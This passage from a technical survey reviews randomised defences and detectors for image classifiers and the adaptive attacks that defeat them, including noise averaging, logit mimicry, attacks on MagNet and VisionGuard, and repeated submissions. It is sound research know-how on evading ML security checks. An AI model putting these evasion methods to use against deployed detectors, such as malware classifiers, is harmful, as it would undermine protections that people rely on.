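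An attacker does not need to try all 12,528 patterns, because the error of a random sample depends on the number of draws and how much the gradients vary, not on the total number of patterns. The earlier attack had overfitted to a fixed set of patterns, so Athalye and colleagues drew patterns at random during the search. Accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded within an L-infinity limit of 0.031, even under the ten-out-of-ten measure.

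Averaging also defeats noise in a classifier's outputs, at least when the attacker has the model. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) added noise to the output probabilities, mainly to stop attackers who can only query the system. These attackers estimate a gradient by changing a pixel slightly in each direction and comparing the outputs. If the pixel changes by 0.0001 each way, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each output creates an error of about 70 in the estimated slope of a probability. On ImageNet, this much noise reduced one such attack's success rate from 69% to 3%, though another still succeeded 73% of the time.

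Park and colleagues note that averaging K queries divides the variance by K, which gives the same 1/√K rule for the error. A query-only attacker who starts with an error of 70 needs about 10,000 queries per measurement to reduce it to 0.7. A white-box attacker has a much easier task because they can compute the gradient through the network. In Park and colleagues' tests, a Carlini-Wagner attack overcame the noise by averaging 10 to 100 samples. Since the noise has a mean of zero and enters only at the output, a white-box attacker could also remove it from the private copy.

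### When the averaged gradient is too noisy

An attack that uses EOT can still be weak. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied a defence that applies random series of changes, such as blurring and added noise, to several copies of an image and averages the predictions. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, standard EOT reduced accuracy from 89.0% to only 70.8% with perturbations limited to 16/255. The paper's improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

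They made three changes. First, they averaged the logits over the draws and then computed the logit gap, whereas the standard attack computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. Second, they reduced the weight of some paths through the network when computing gradients, a technique that helps adversarial examples transfer between models. Third, they used an optimiser that combines several running totals of past gradients, so each step also uses information from earlier draws. The optimiser alone left 23% accuracy, and the other two changes with no running totals left 51%.

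Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower gradient variance, and the strongest attacks had the lowest variance. The choice of attack mattered much less on CIFAR-10, where standard EOT reduced accuracy to 33.8% and the improved attack reduced it to 29.9%. Even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

Poor approximations to the gradient can have a similar effect. Sitawarin and colleagues tested an earlier defence of the same type against two attacks that both averaged over the randomness. Accuracy was 52.3% under the attack that used trained networks to approximate most of the transformations, but only 25.2% under the one that used exact gradients wherever they existed.

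A standard attack package can also make a randomised defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette even with EOT. One reason is that it usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification. That is enough against a fixed classifier, but a randomised one may classify the same image correctly on another draw. The attacker would do better to continue until the image is misclassified on most draws.

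Sitawarin and colleagues describe a randomised defence as an ensemble of many models. The attacker optimises an image against some of them and hopes it also fools the rest. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same idea to defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean an image before classification. Image changes optimised for different random draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws with EOT gave better gradients than using a single draw, but the average direction still differed from the best direction for the draw used at test time.

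### A detector that measures the effect of noise

Some detectors use randomness to measure a property of the image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed adding random noise to an image and watching how its logits change. They argued that adversarial changes are fragile, so noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. For predicted class y and each other class i, the detector computes

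S(x) = E[Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)ᵧ] − (Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ᵧ)

where η is the noise. S is the amount by which class y's lead over class i shrinks, on average, when the detector adds noise. After adjusting for how much each pair of classes normally varies, the detector rejects the image if S is too high for any i.

Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 99% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with less than 1% false positives. They also tested an attack that averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, which they modelled on Carlini and Wagner's dropout attack. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false positives.

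*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why averaging was not enough. In this invented example, an attacker wants an image of a cat to be labelled "dog", and the detector rejects an image if the lead of "dog" over "cat" falls by more than 2.

| Image labelled "dog" | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
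| Real dog | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat, smallest change that works | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 |
| Cat, ordinary PGD | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Cat, PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cat, imitating a real dog | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The smallest successful change leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that noise reverses the label. Ordinary PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, and noise removes much of that confidence. Averaging over noise makes the wrong label survive it, but that label's lead on the image without noise is still abnormally high, so the lead falls too much when noise is added. Extra confidence can therefore expose the attack to this detector, although it helped the attacker against the dropout detector by lowering U.

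### Imitating ordinary logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, avoided this problem by copying the logits of ordinary images. For each class, they computed two profiles: the average logits of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to that class, and the average logits of the same images with noise. Their logit mimicry attack then minimises

α · ‖Z(x′) − hₜ‖₂ + (1 − α) · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′ₜ‖₂

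where hₜ and h′ₜ are the target class's profiles without and with noise, and α is 0.25. If both terms are small, the image has the target label, and its logits change under noise about as much as those of an ordinary image.

The experiment tested four noise levels on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and 256 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the share of adversarial images that Roth and colleagues' test caught at a 5% false positive rate.

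| Noise level | Attack ignoring the detector | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The detector rejected mimicry images less often than ordinary ones. The averaged attack's result depends heavily on the threshold. At noise level 0.1 and a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught only 3.6% of the averaged attack's images. The comparison may be a little unfair to averaging, because Hosseini and colleagues ran that attack with κ = 50. This setting encourages the excessive confidence that the detector tests for, so a smaller κ might have done better.

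Tramèr and colleagues independently developed a similar attack, which copies the logits of a single ordinary image from another class. They ran it with and without averaging over noise. Combined with Roth and colleagues' results, their results show the separate effects of copying logits and averaging over noise. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Averages over noise | Imitates ordinary logits | Detected |
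|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD (Roth and colleagues) | No | No | 99.1% |
| Averaged PGD (Roth and colleagues) | Yes | No | 71.4% |
| Logit matching (Tramèr and colleagues) | No | Yes | 17% |
| Averaged logit matching (Tramèr and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 0% |

Imitating the logits accounts for most of the improvement, and averaging removes the remaining detections. The attacker therefore has to both average over the randomness and target the statistic the detector measures. The dropout attack did both with a single loss, because making the sampled networks agree also lowers U.

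Including the detector's statistic in the attack's objective does not guarantee success. Roth and colleagues tried following the gradient of their own test, but averaging the classifier's loss worked better. Matching a complete set of ordinary logits gave the attack a clearer objective. Tramèr and colleagues caution that logit matching would probably not work if the detector guarded an adversarially trained classifier, because small changes to an image cannot easily reproduce another class's logits in such a classifier.

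### Retraining the detector

Hosseini and colleagues next asked whether a better detector could use the same information. They trained a small neural network to classify images as ordinary or adversarial from their logits without noise and their average logits with noise. At noise level 0.1 and a 5% false positive rate, it detected 93.5% of images from the averaged attack, compared with 48.8% for the original test. It detected only 1.6% of mimicry images, which were not in its training data.

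After they retrained it on mimicry images, it caught 62.7% of them. The attacker then added the new detector's score to the objective:

α · (mimicry loss) + (1 − α) · (−log p), where p is the detector's probability that the image is ordinary

The detection rate fell to 1.7%, and every image still fooled the classifier. The detector had learned small differences between mimicry images and real ones, and the attacker could remove those differences once the objective included the detector's score.

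In the last round, they attacked and retrained the detector 25 times, each time training it on 1,000 new adversarial images and 1,000 ordinary ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images, but only 2.9% of images from a new attack aimed at it. A tester who reused only the original mimicry attack would have thought the retraining had worked.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they cover only one detector design on one CIFAR-10 classifier that was not adversarially trained. Training against adaptive attacks has since worked better for other detectors, such as the fixed detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far.

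## How much protection randomness gives

Attackers broke the dropout detector and Roth and colleagues' noise test by averaging over the random values and targeting the right statistic. Randomness may still be useful, because different forms of it deny the attacker different things.

A defender can make a random choice once, such as which features the detector reads, and keep it secret. The detector is then fixed, but the attacker has no exact copy on which to search or screen images. A defender can also make a fresh choice for each input from a known set of detectors. The attacker has a copy of every detector in the set but cannot know which one will check the next image. Added noise is a fresh choice from a continuous range. It mainly prevents the attacker from precisely measuring a gradient or the system's answer to a query.

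### MagNet's eight autoencoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) takes the idea of a random choice from cryptography, where a cipher stays secure as long as nobody can guess the key. The defence uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images reproduces those well and other inputs less well. MagNet rejects an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original. If it accepts the image, it gives the classifier a reconstruction from an autoencoder called the reformer, which is meant to remove any small adversarial changes.

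A Carlini-Wagner attack that included the reformer succeeded on every image. Meng and Chen therefore trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each image. Accuracy was close to 0% when they used the autoencoder they had attacked, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they used any of the others. With a random pick it was about 81%, as we should expect if the defender avoids the attacked autoencoder seven times in eight and then classifies about 92.5% of images correctly.

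This test favoured the defence. The attack could handle only one network, so Meng and Chen removed MagNet's detectors and tested only the reformer. To compensate, they set κ to 0, which leaves each image just past the decision boundary, where a slightly different reconstruction can restore the right label. The attack also targeted a single autoencoder. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* points out that nobody had tried averaging the gradient over all eight, which would have taken little extra computation.

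Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked the whole defence, detectors included, without using any of the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ and Dⱼ are the attacker's own reformers and detectors, ℓ is the usual logit loss with κ = 1, and the attack searches for both weights, c and d. Carlini and Wagner set each threshold τⱼ to reject 1% of ordinary images, a stricter test than MagNet's 0.1%, so that the adversarial images would pass the real detectors by a margin. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10, but it had to change the images more than an attack on an unprotected classifier did.

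An image that fools 32 independently trained autoencoders will probably fool another one from the same training process. The attack therefore worked even though MagNet picked its autoencoder at random and kept the parameters secret. To resist it, MagNet would have needed autoencoders whose weaknesses differed much more between training runs.

### Varying the compression in VisionGuard

In *VisionGuard*, Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) proposed a detector that classifies an image before and after JPEG compression. It measures the difference between the two lists of class probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. The divergence depends on which list comes first, so the detector computes it both ways and rejects the image if the smaller value is too high. With two classes, a change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives 0.23, while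 a change to 88% and 12% gives 0.002.

Kantaros and colleagues place defence against white-box attacks outside their paper's scope, but discuss such attacks briefly. They accept that an attacker may be able to evade the detector by adding the divergence to the Carlini-Wagner objective. They suggest varying the compression quality, or the transformation itself, at random for each image. As evidence, they show that several transformations detect ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks about equally well but give very different divergences. These are the figures for one setting of the attack on ImageNet.

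| Transformation | AUC | Mean divergence of attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.9% | 0.457 |
| JPEG, quality 92 | 85.6% | 0.128 |
| JPEG, quality 98 | 85.0% | 0.074 |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 87.9% | 0.985 |

In another setting of the same attack, the AUC varied more between transformations, from 82.4% with the median filter to 97.9% with JPEG at quality 92.

In the preliminary white-box test, the attacker used a divergence very different from the detector's, and the AUC fell by only 2% to 5%. Kantaros and colleagues add that the attack heavily distorted the images. This test shows that an attacker who guesses the wrong divergence does badly, but an informed attacker could avoid guessing by adding the divergences for all four transformations to the objective, with a smooth approximation of the JPEG step. An image whose probabilities barely change under all four transformations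 would pass whichever divergence the detector computes. Nobody reports having tried this attack on VisionGuard.

Kantaros and colleagues also claim that the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues cannot be randomised because of how it works. This seems too strong. The detector compares an image with training images of the predicted class, so a defender could use a new random sample of them for each input. However, this would probably not help. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector on MNIST without using any of the defender's training images, so the choice of sample seems to matter little.

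### A bank of neuron subsets

Fisher and colleagues designed their detector for random selection from the start. They reasoned that an attack mostly alters the neurons that determine the label, while many others keep some information about the true class. To build the bank for one class, they record activations in the network's last layers for ordinary images of that class and for images of other things that an attack has caused the network to place in it. They then draw random sets of 50 neurons and average the activations in each set. If this average differs enough between the two groups of images, they add the set to the bank as a "fingerprint".

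The detector fits a normal curve to each fingerprint's values in each group. For a new image, it takes several fingerprints for the predicted class and adds up

log P_attack(F) − log P_clean(F)

where F is the fingerprint's value and the two probabilities come from the two curves. A high total means that the image resembles attacked images more than ordinary ones.

On ImageNet, with 20 fingerprints per image and a 1% false positive rate, this rule caught 96.5% to 98.7% of adversarial images, depending on the network and the attack. With simpler rules and higher false positive rates, detection ranged from 93.6% to 99.9%. The 20 fingerprints were the best of 100,000 random sets, so random draws from a large bank would probably do somewhat worse. None of the attacks took the detector into account, and Fisher and colleagues did not test an attacker who averages over the bank. The results therefore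 show that good fingerprints are plentiful, but not that choosing among them at random stops an informed attacker.

Averaging over this bank looks easy. If a fingerprint's two curves have means μ_a and μ_c and the same variance σ², its contribution to the total simplifies to

((μ_a − μ_c) / σ²) · (F − (μ_a + μ_c) / 2)

F is an average of activations, so the mean score over the whole bank is one weighted sum of activations plus a constant. An attacker could compute this sum exactly, without sampling, and add it to the objective as a penalty. An experiment would be needed to show whether small changes to an image can lower the sum far enough.

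Detection improved as the detector combined more fingerprints per image, until it reached 20 to 40. But combining more fingerprints also brings each total closer to the bank's average, which makes the verdict easier to predict.

Random selection does not always prevent offline screening either. With a detection rate of 99.9%, one adversarial image in a thousand could pass almost every draw, and an attacker can find that image by testing each candidate on many draws offline. If every image instead passes one draw in a thousand, the attacker gains nothing by screening. All the fingerprints use the same network, so some images may well pass far more often than others.

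### Secret features and secret fingerprints

*Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) tests randomised detectors on a related task, detecting whether someone has edited a photograph, for example by resizing it. The attacker wants an edited photograph to pass as an original. The defender uses a secret key to select some of the features that a network computes, then trains a new classifier on those alone. The table shows the results for resizing with one of the paper's two networks, under two gradient attacks on the original network.

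| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Caught under iterative sign attack | Caught under L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,728 | 98.0% | 0.6% | 20.3% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% | 62.0% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 61.6% | 65.6% |

Using only 30 features lowered ordinary accuracy by one point and greatly improved detection under attack. With the other network, however, a classifier retrained on all the features caught 75% of resized images under the iterative sign attack, while one using ten random features caught 60%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the random selection. Barni and colleagues leave to future work an attack that averages over possible selections.

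Averaging failed in one test, reported by Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*. Their fingerprints differ from those of Fisher and colleagues. Each is a small random change to the image, paired with the change it should cause in the logits. They train the classifier to produce these logit changes around ordinary images, and reject an image if its logit changes do not match those expected for any class. On CIFAR-10, they tested an attacker who knew the network's weights and how the defender generates fingerprints, but not the fingerprints themselves. The attacker drew new fingerprints at each of 50,000 steps, and the detector's AUC was still 100%. It was 99.85% when the attacker also knew the expected logit changes.

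The likely reason is that the network has learned only the defender's own fingerprints, so its responses to other random changes reveal little about its responses to the secret ones. MagNet's classifier had not learned the defender's secret, and an attacker could replace the autoencoders with others. But the fingerprint test used only 100 images, and an attacker might be able to work out the fingerprints from the weights. Dathathri and colleagues argue that trying every combination would take too long, but this does not rule out a search guided by gradients. Carlini estimated the honeypot defence's secret signature without trying combinations. The protection is much weaker once the attacker knows the fingerprints. Dathathri and colleagues developed an attack that then fools the detector, although it needs a lot of computation.

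*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also proposes using a secret key, in this case to encrypt each file before the model reads it. The paper notes that attackers can often approximate a defender's pre-processing because there are few common options. Encrypting with a key makes the number of options enormous, but the protection still depends on keeping the key secret.

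### Repeated attempts

Making a fresh random choice for each input helps an attacker who resubmits a rejected image, because each try is a new chance to evade the detector. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. As with offline screening, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − pᴺ, where p is the detector's chance of catching the image on each try.

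| Caught per try | Tries for a 90% chance of success | Average rejections before a success | Chance of success within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 88% |
| 90% | 22 | 9 | 27% |
| 99% | 230 | 99 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 999 | 0.3% |

Lucas and colleagues assume that an attacker can keep trying with little effort and no risk. This fits a classifier defence, which doesn't alert the defender when an attack fails. A detector raises an alarm each time it rejects an input, so the defender can block an account after three alarms. If the detector catches 90% of attempts, this cuts the attacker's chance of getting at least one past it from near certainty to 27%. Blocking accounts does little to stop an attacker who can open many of them.

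Lucas and colleagues compare a randomised defence with a fixed version that draws its random values once and keeps them. If p is the probability that the randomised version handles an input correctly on one try, pᴺ is the probability that it does so N times in a row. They state that pᴺ ≤ q is guaranteed, where q is the probability that the fixed version handles the input correctly. This holds on average, but not for every input. Before the values are drawn, the fixed version's chance of catching a given image is p, which is at least pᴺ. After the draw, it catches that image either always or never, so q is 1 or 0. If the draw was unlucky, q is 0, while a randomised version with p = 0.9 still has about a 10% chance of catching the image 22 times in a row.

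Randomised smoothing is a classifier defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and outputs the most common label. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, its accuracy over repeated tries was lower than that of a version that reused the same noise, even with 100 noisy copies, the number its developers had used. The experiment used ordinary test images, so it separates the effect of repetition from that of an attack.

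The fixed version does better in this comparison partly because the attacker only repeats one image. An attacker who knows the fixed values can test many images offline and send one that is certain to pass. If the detector draws new random values each time, that attacker can no longer be certain the image will pass. A defender could make repeating an image useless by computing the random values from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same values. But changing one pixel slightly would then give the attacker new values and another chance.

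### Fixed versions of random defences

If randomness itself makes a defence robust, fixing the random values should remove most of the robustness. Lucas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with three classifiers, none of which was a detector, and attacked each version with PGD.

The fixed and random versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once they used about five noisy copies per image. A defence based on an energy model, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data, was almost equally robust with fixed noise and with fresh noise.

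Diffusion purification, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, depended more on randomness. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and cycling through three gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, not from its randomness.

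The results with two and three patterns may overstate the protection that randomness gives. An attacker who knows all three patterns can compute the gradient for each and average them exactly, which takes three times the computation. Lucas and colleagues do not describe such an attack, so the recovery from 67% to 88% may reflect how easily a changing pattern disrupts PGD rather than how hard the images are to attack.

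Randomness can even help an attacker who doesn't account for it. The defence in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* places autoencoders at several points in a network and randomly switches each one on or off. Images made to fool the undefended MNIST classifier fooled the defended one 1.4% of the time when every autoencoder was on, and 14% of the time when they were switched randomly. This is probably because random switching sometimes leaves most of the autoencoders off. An attack that targeted the random version directly succeeded 98.4% of the time.

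A defence that averages its outputs over many random draws is almost a fixed function. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this point about a classifier that averages its logits over random transformations of an image, and argues that a fair test should measure this average. An image that fools the classifier on one draw, or on an average of a few, may not fool it on the full average.

Fresh noise lets randomised smoothing guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter its label. A small change to the image can only slightly change the share of its noisy copies that receive each label. A large enough majority for one label therefore proves, with high statistical confidence, that no change within a certain distance can alter the result. The proof requires the noise to be a fair random sample, so the version with fixed noise loses the guarantee, although the attacks did no better against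 that version.

### Random pre-processing

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five randomised defences that earlier attacks had broken by averaging over random draws. They used only one draw per step, usually with smaller or more numerous steps, and their success rates still ranged from 96.1%, against Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector, to 100%. Most of these defences were not random enough to disrupt even an ordinary iterative attack.

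Averaging over several random draws did help the attack when the randomness was stronger. Against randomised smoothing with strong noise on ImageNet, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. But strong randomness harms accuracy on ordinary images, so defenders usually train the classifier on randomly transformed images until its labels no longer depend on the draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection.

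They prove the trade-off in a simple model. Inputs from two classes follow normal distributions with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, and the classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds to each input a random number with a mean of 1. The table gives the results when that number also has a variance of 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct in both cases |
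|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, boundary adjusted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift leaves fewer inputs correctly classified overall (last column), because the defence misclassifies many of them before any attack. It appears to help only when robustness is measured as Gao and colleagues measure it (third column). The majority vote restores ordinary accuracy and returns robustness to its original level.

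In experiments on Imagenette, too, a series of up to six random transformations gave some protection before retraining. After retraining, accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90% and the attacks succeeded nearly every time.

A detector faces a similar problem, because it has to accept ordinary images on almost every random draw. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for randomness whose effects vary only on adversarial inputs. VisionGuard and the noise test of Roth and colleagues are both designed to use such randomness, but an attacker can search for an adversarial image that is as stable as an ordinary one.

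Other studies of random pre-processing reached similar conclusions. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three defences it tested. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps unless a defence has a principled reason to use it.

### When a mixture can beat its best member

Choosing among detectors at random is a strategy in a game. The defender gives detector i the probability wᵢ, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, looks for a misclassified image x′ that maximises

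Σᵢ wᵢ · passᵢ(x′), where passᵢ(x′) is 1 if detector i accepts x′ and 0 if it rejects it

MTDeep, a 2017 proposal, studied this kind of game for classifiers when the attacker already has a strong attack on each one. It introduced differential immunity, a measure of the most a defender can gain by switching between classifiers.

In MagNet's test, each of eight autoencoders had almost no accuracy against the attack aimed at it, but choosing among them at random with equal probability kept about 81% accuracy against any one of the eight attacks. When every detector is vulnerable on a given image, randomising helps only if no single altered version passes them all, because such a version would succeed whatever the probabilities are. Low transfer of attacks between detectors does not establish this, since an attacker can optimise one image against all of them.

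Even when a mixture beats each of its members, some fixed rule does at least as well against the strongest possible attacker. Let a(x) be the probability that the randomised detector accepts x, and consider a fixed detector that accepts x whenever a(x) > α. Imagine drawing the threshold α evenly between 0 and 1:

- For an ordinary image, the share of thresholds that reject it is 1 − a(x), which is also the randomised detector's chance of rejecting it.
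- For an attack, let a* be the highest acceptance probability that any misclassified image within the distortion limit reaches. The attacker can evade the fixed detector when a* > α, which is true for a share a* of thresholds. The best attack on the randomised detector also succeeds with probability a*.

The randomised detector's rate of each kind of error equals the fixed detectors' average rate over all thresholds. So however the defender weighs the two errors against each other, at least one fixed threshold does at least as well as the randomised detector.

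Suppose that eight detectors accept every ordinary image, and that any adversarial image passes at most one of them. Picking one detector at random lets the best attack through 12.5% of the time, while requiring at least five to accept blocks it. The random pick takes less computation, because it runs one detector instead of eight. This comparison assumes that the attacker can find the best image against either system, but a real search may do worse against one than the other.

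### Which randomness survives which attacker

The table gives the most likely outcome for each combination. Most of the experiments were on classifiers, so there is less evidence for detectors.

| Attacker | Secret choice made once | Fresh choice from a known set | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defence | Often helps | Often helps, but can do worse than a fixed version | Often helps |
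| Can only send queries | Helps until one image passes, which then keeps working | Helps if retries are costly | Helps until the attacker can afford to average |
| Knows the design and averages over possible choices | Failed for MagNet, held in one small test of built-in fingerprints | Fails if one image can pass most of the set | Usually fails, unless the defence has a proof |
| Also learns any secret | Becomes an ordinary fixed detector | Nothing further to learn | Nothing further to learn |

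Randomness is most clearly useful against attackers who can only query the system. Gao and colleagues agree that it makes attacks harder for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the transformations. However, a persistent attacker may infer the transformations and average over them offline unless the defender keeps changing them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes random pre-processing as a way to mislead query-only attackers about the true loss, but warns that it can also change the labels that ordinary images receive. Altering only the reported scores avoids this problem, but does nothing against an attacker who has the model.

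## What evasion costs in distortion and computing time

A detector that attackers can evade may still make attacks harder. It can force attackers to change images so much that people notice, or to search longer for a change that works. Someone also has to design the attack, although AI agents can now do part of this work.

### Distortion with and without a detector

To measure how much extra distortion is needed to evade a detector, a tester attacks the classifier alone, attacks it again with the detector in place, and compares the mean distortions. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 with their L2 attack.

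| Dataset | Defence | Mean L2 distortion without it | Mean L2 distortion with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blur filter | 2.05 | 2.05 | None |
| MNIST | Grosse (extra class) | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| MNIST | Gong (separate network) | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| MNIST | Kernel density | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Metzen (reads inner layers) | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
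| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | about 0.22 | 1.1 | about 400% |

Carlini and Wagner give only the final distortion for dropout on CIFAR-10 and say it is five times larger than the baseline, which would therefore be about 0.22. The detectors of Grosse and Gong raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 by less than 5%.

They also call dropout's 3.68 the largest distortion any defence required, but their figure for the kernel density detector is higher. Elsewhere they rank the density detector first on MNIST and dropout first overall, which fits the numbers better.

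### Relative and absolute increases

Distortion can increase by a large percentage without people noticing the change. Metzen's detector raised the distortion by 34%, and the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 raised it to five times the original level, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner judged that people could begin to notice the changes at a distortion of 3.81, and that 3.68 was close to that point. These judgments are their own impressions of sample images, not measurements with human viewers.

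L2 distortions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are hard to compare directly because the images differ in size. An L2 distortion of 3.81 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would change each pixel by about 35 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while a distortion of 1.1 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by only about 5 steps. Attacking even an undefended MNIST classifier takes about 19 steps per pixel.

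In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments, attacks on a different undefended CIFAR-10 network needed a mean distortion of 0.33, more than the 0.227 needed against the later network with Metzen's detector. Switching classifiers may therefore increase the distortion an attack needs more than adding this detector does, although the two experiments may also have differed in other ways.

A weak baseline can make a defence seem more effective than it is. The most robust of Bhagoji and colleagues' PCA-based classifiers kept 25 components, and fooling it required nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. However, these were small, fully connected networks with little robustness to begin with. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, its robustness did not improve.

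Results on MNIST can be especially misleading. The kernel density detector was the hardest to evade there but useless on CIFAR-10, where attackers could ignore it. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with similar training images, and that related methods were already known to protect MNIST. Attacking an undefended MNIST classifier also takes more than half the distortion that people begin to notice, so a detector can make the attack visible without doubling the distortion. On CIFAR-10, even a fivefold increase in distortion did not make the attack visible.

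### What the attacker's knowledge is worth

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters has to make images that transfer from a substitute model, which usually takes larger changes. The table gives mean L2 distortions on MNIST. Attacks made without the parameters succeeded 98% of the time in all three cases.

| System | Attacker has the parameters | Attacker lacks the parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
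| Undefended classifier | 2.05 | 5.1 | 149% |
| Grosse's detector | 2.26 | 5.3 | 135% |
| Dropout detector | 3.68 | 4.23 | 15% |

Keeping the undefended classifier's parameters secret raised the attacker's distortion much more than adding Grosse's detector did. Against an attacker without the parameters, the detector raised distortion by only 4%, from 5.1 to 5.3. Both distortions are well above 3.81, so people would probably notice them.

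With dropout, knowing the parameters helped the attacker much less. Fooling randomly sampled networks is much like attacking an unknown model, so the white-box attack was almost as hard as an attack without the parameters. The same seems to be true on CIFAR-10, where images that transferred needed about four times the usual distortion and images that evaded dropout needed about five times. Carlini and Wagner counted this as a success for the defence and called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

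Dropout did not increase the distortion needed for transfer attacks, however. They needed 4.23 against dropout, compared with 5.1 against an undefended classifier, probably because the dropout attack optimises each image against many sampled networks, which helps the images transfer. An attacker could use a similar method on a hidden classifier without dropout, so 5.1 may overstate the distortion needed to attack one.

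Hiding only the detector gives less protection than hiding the classifier too. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the parameters of a detector like Metzen's, 84% of images evaded the detector without extra distortion. Increasing the distortion by 28% raised this to 98%. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with none of the defender's training images needed no extra distortion.

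Knowing the type of defence can help an attacker more than knowing its parameters. Attackers who ignored the blur filter needed three times the distortion for their images to remain effective after blurring, while those who accounted for it needed no extra distortion.

### Cost under a fixed distortion limit

Many newer attacks search within a fixed distortion limit, so a detector lowers their success rate instead of increasing the distortion they need. The four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked barely lowered the success rate at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. The paper also gives results for a much stricter threshold, at which each detector rejects half of all ordinary images. The table shows the success rate of the better attack on each detector at that threshold.

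| Detector | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | 44.1% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 54% | 62% |

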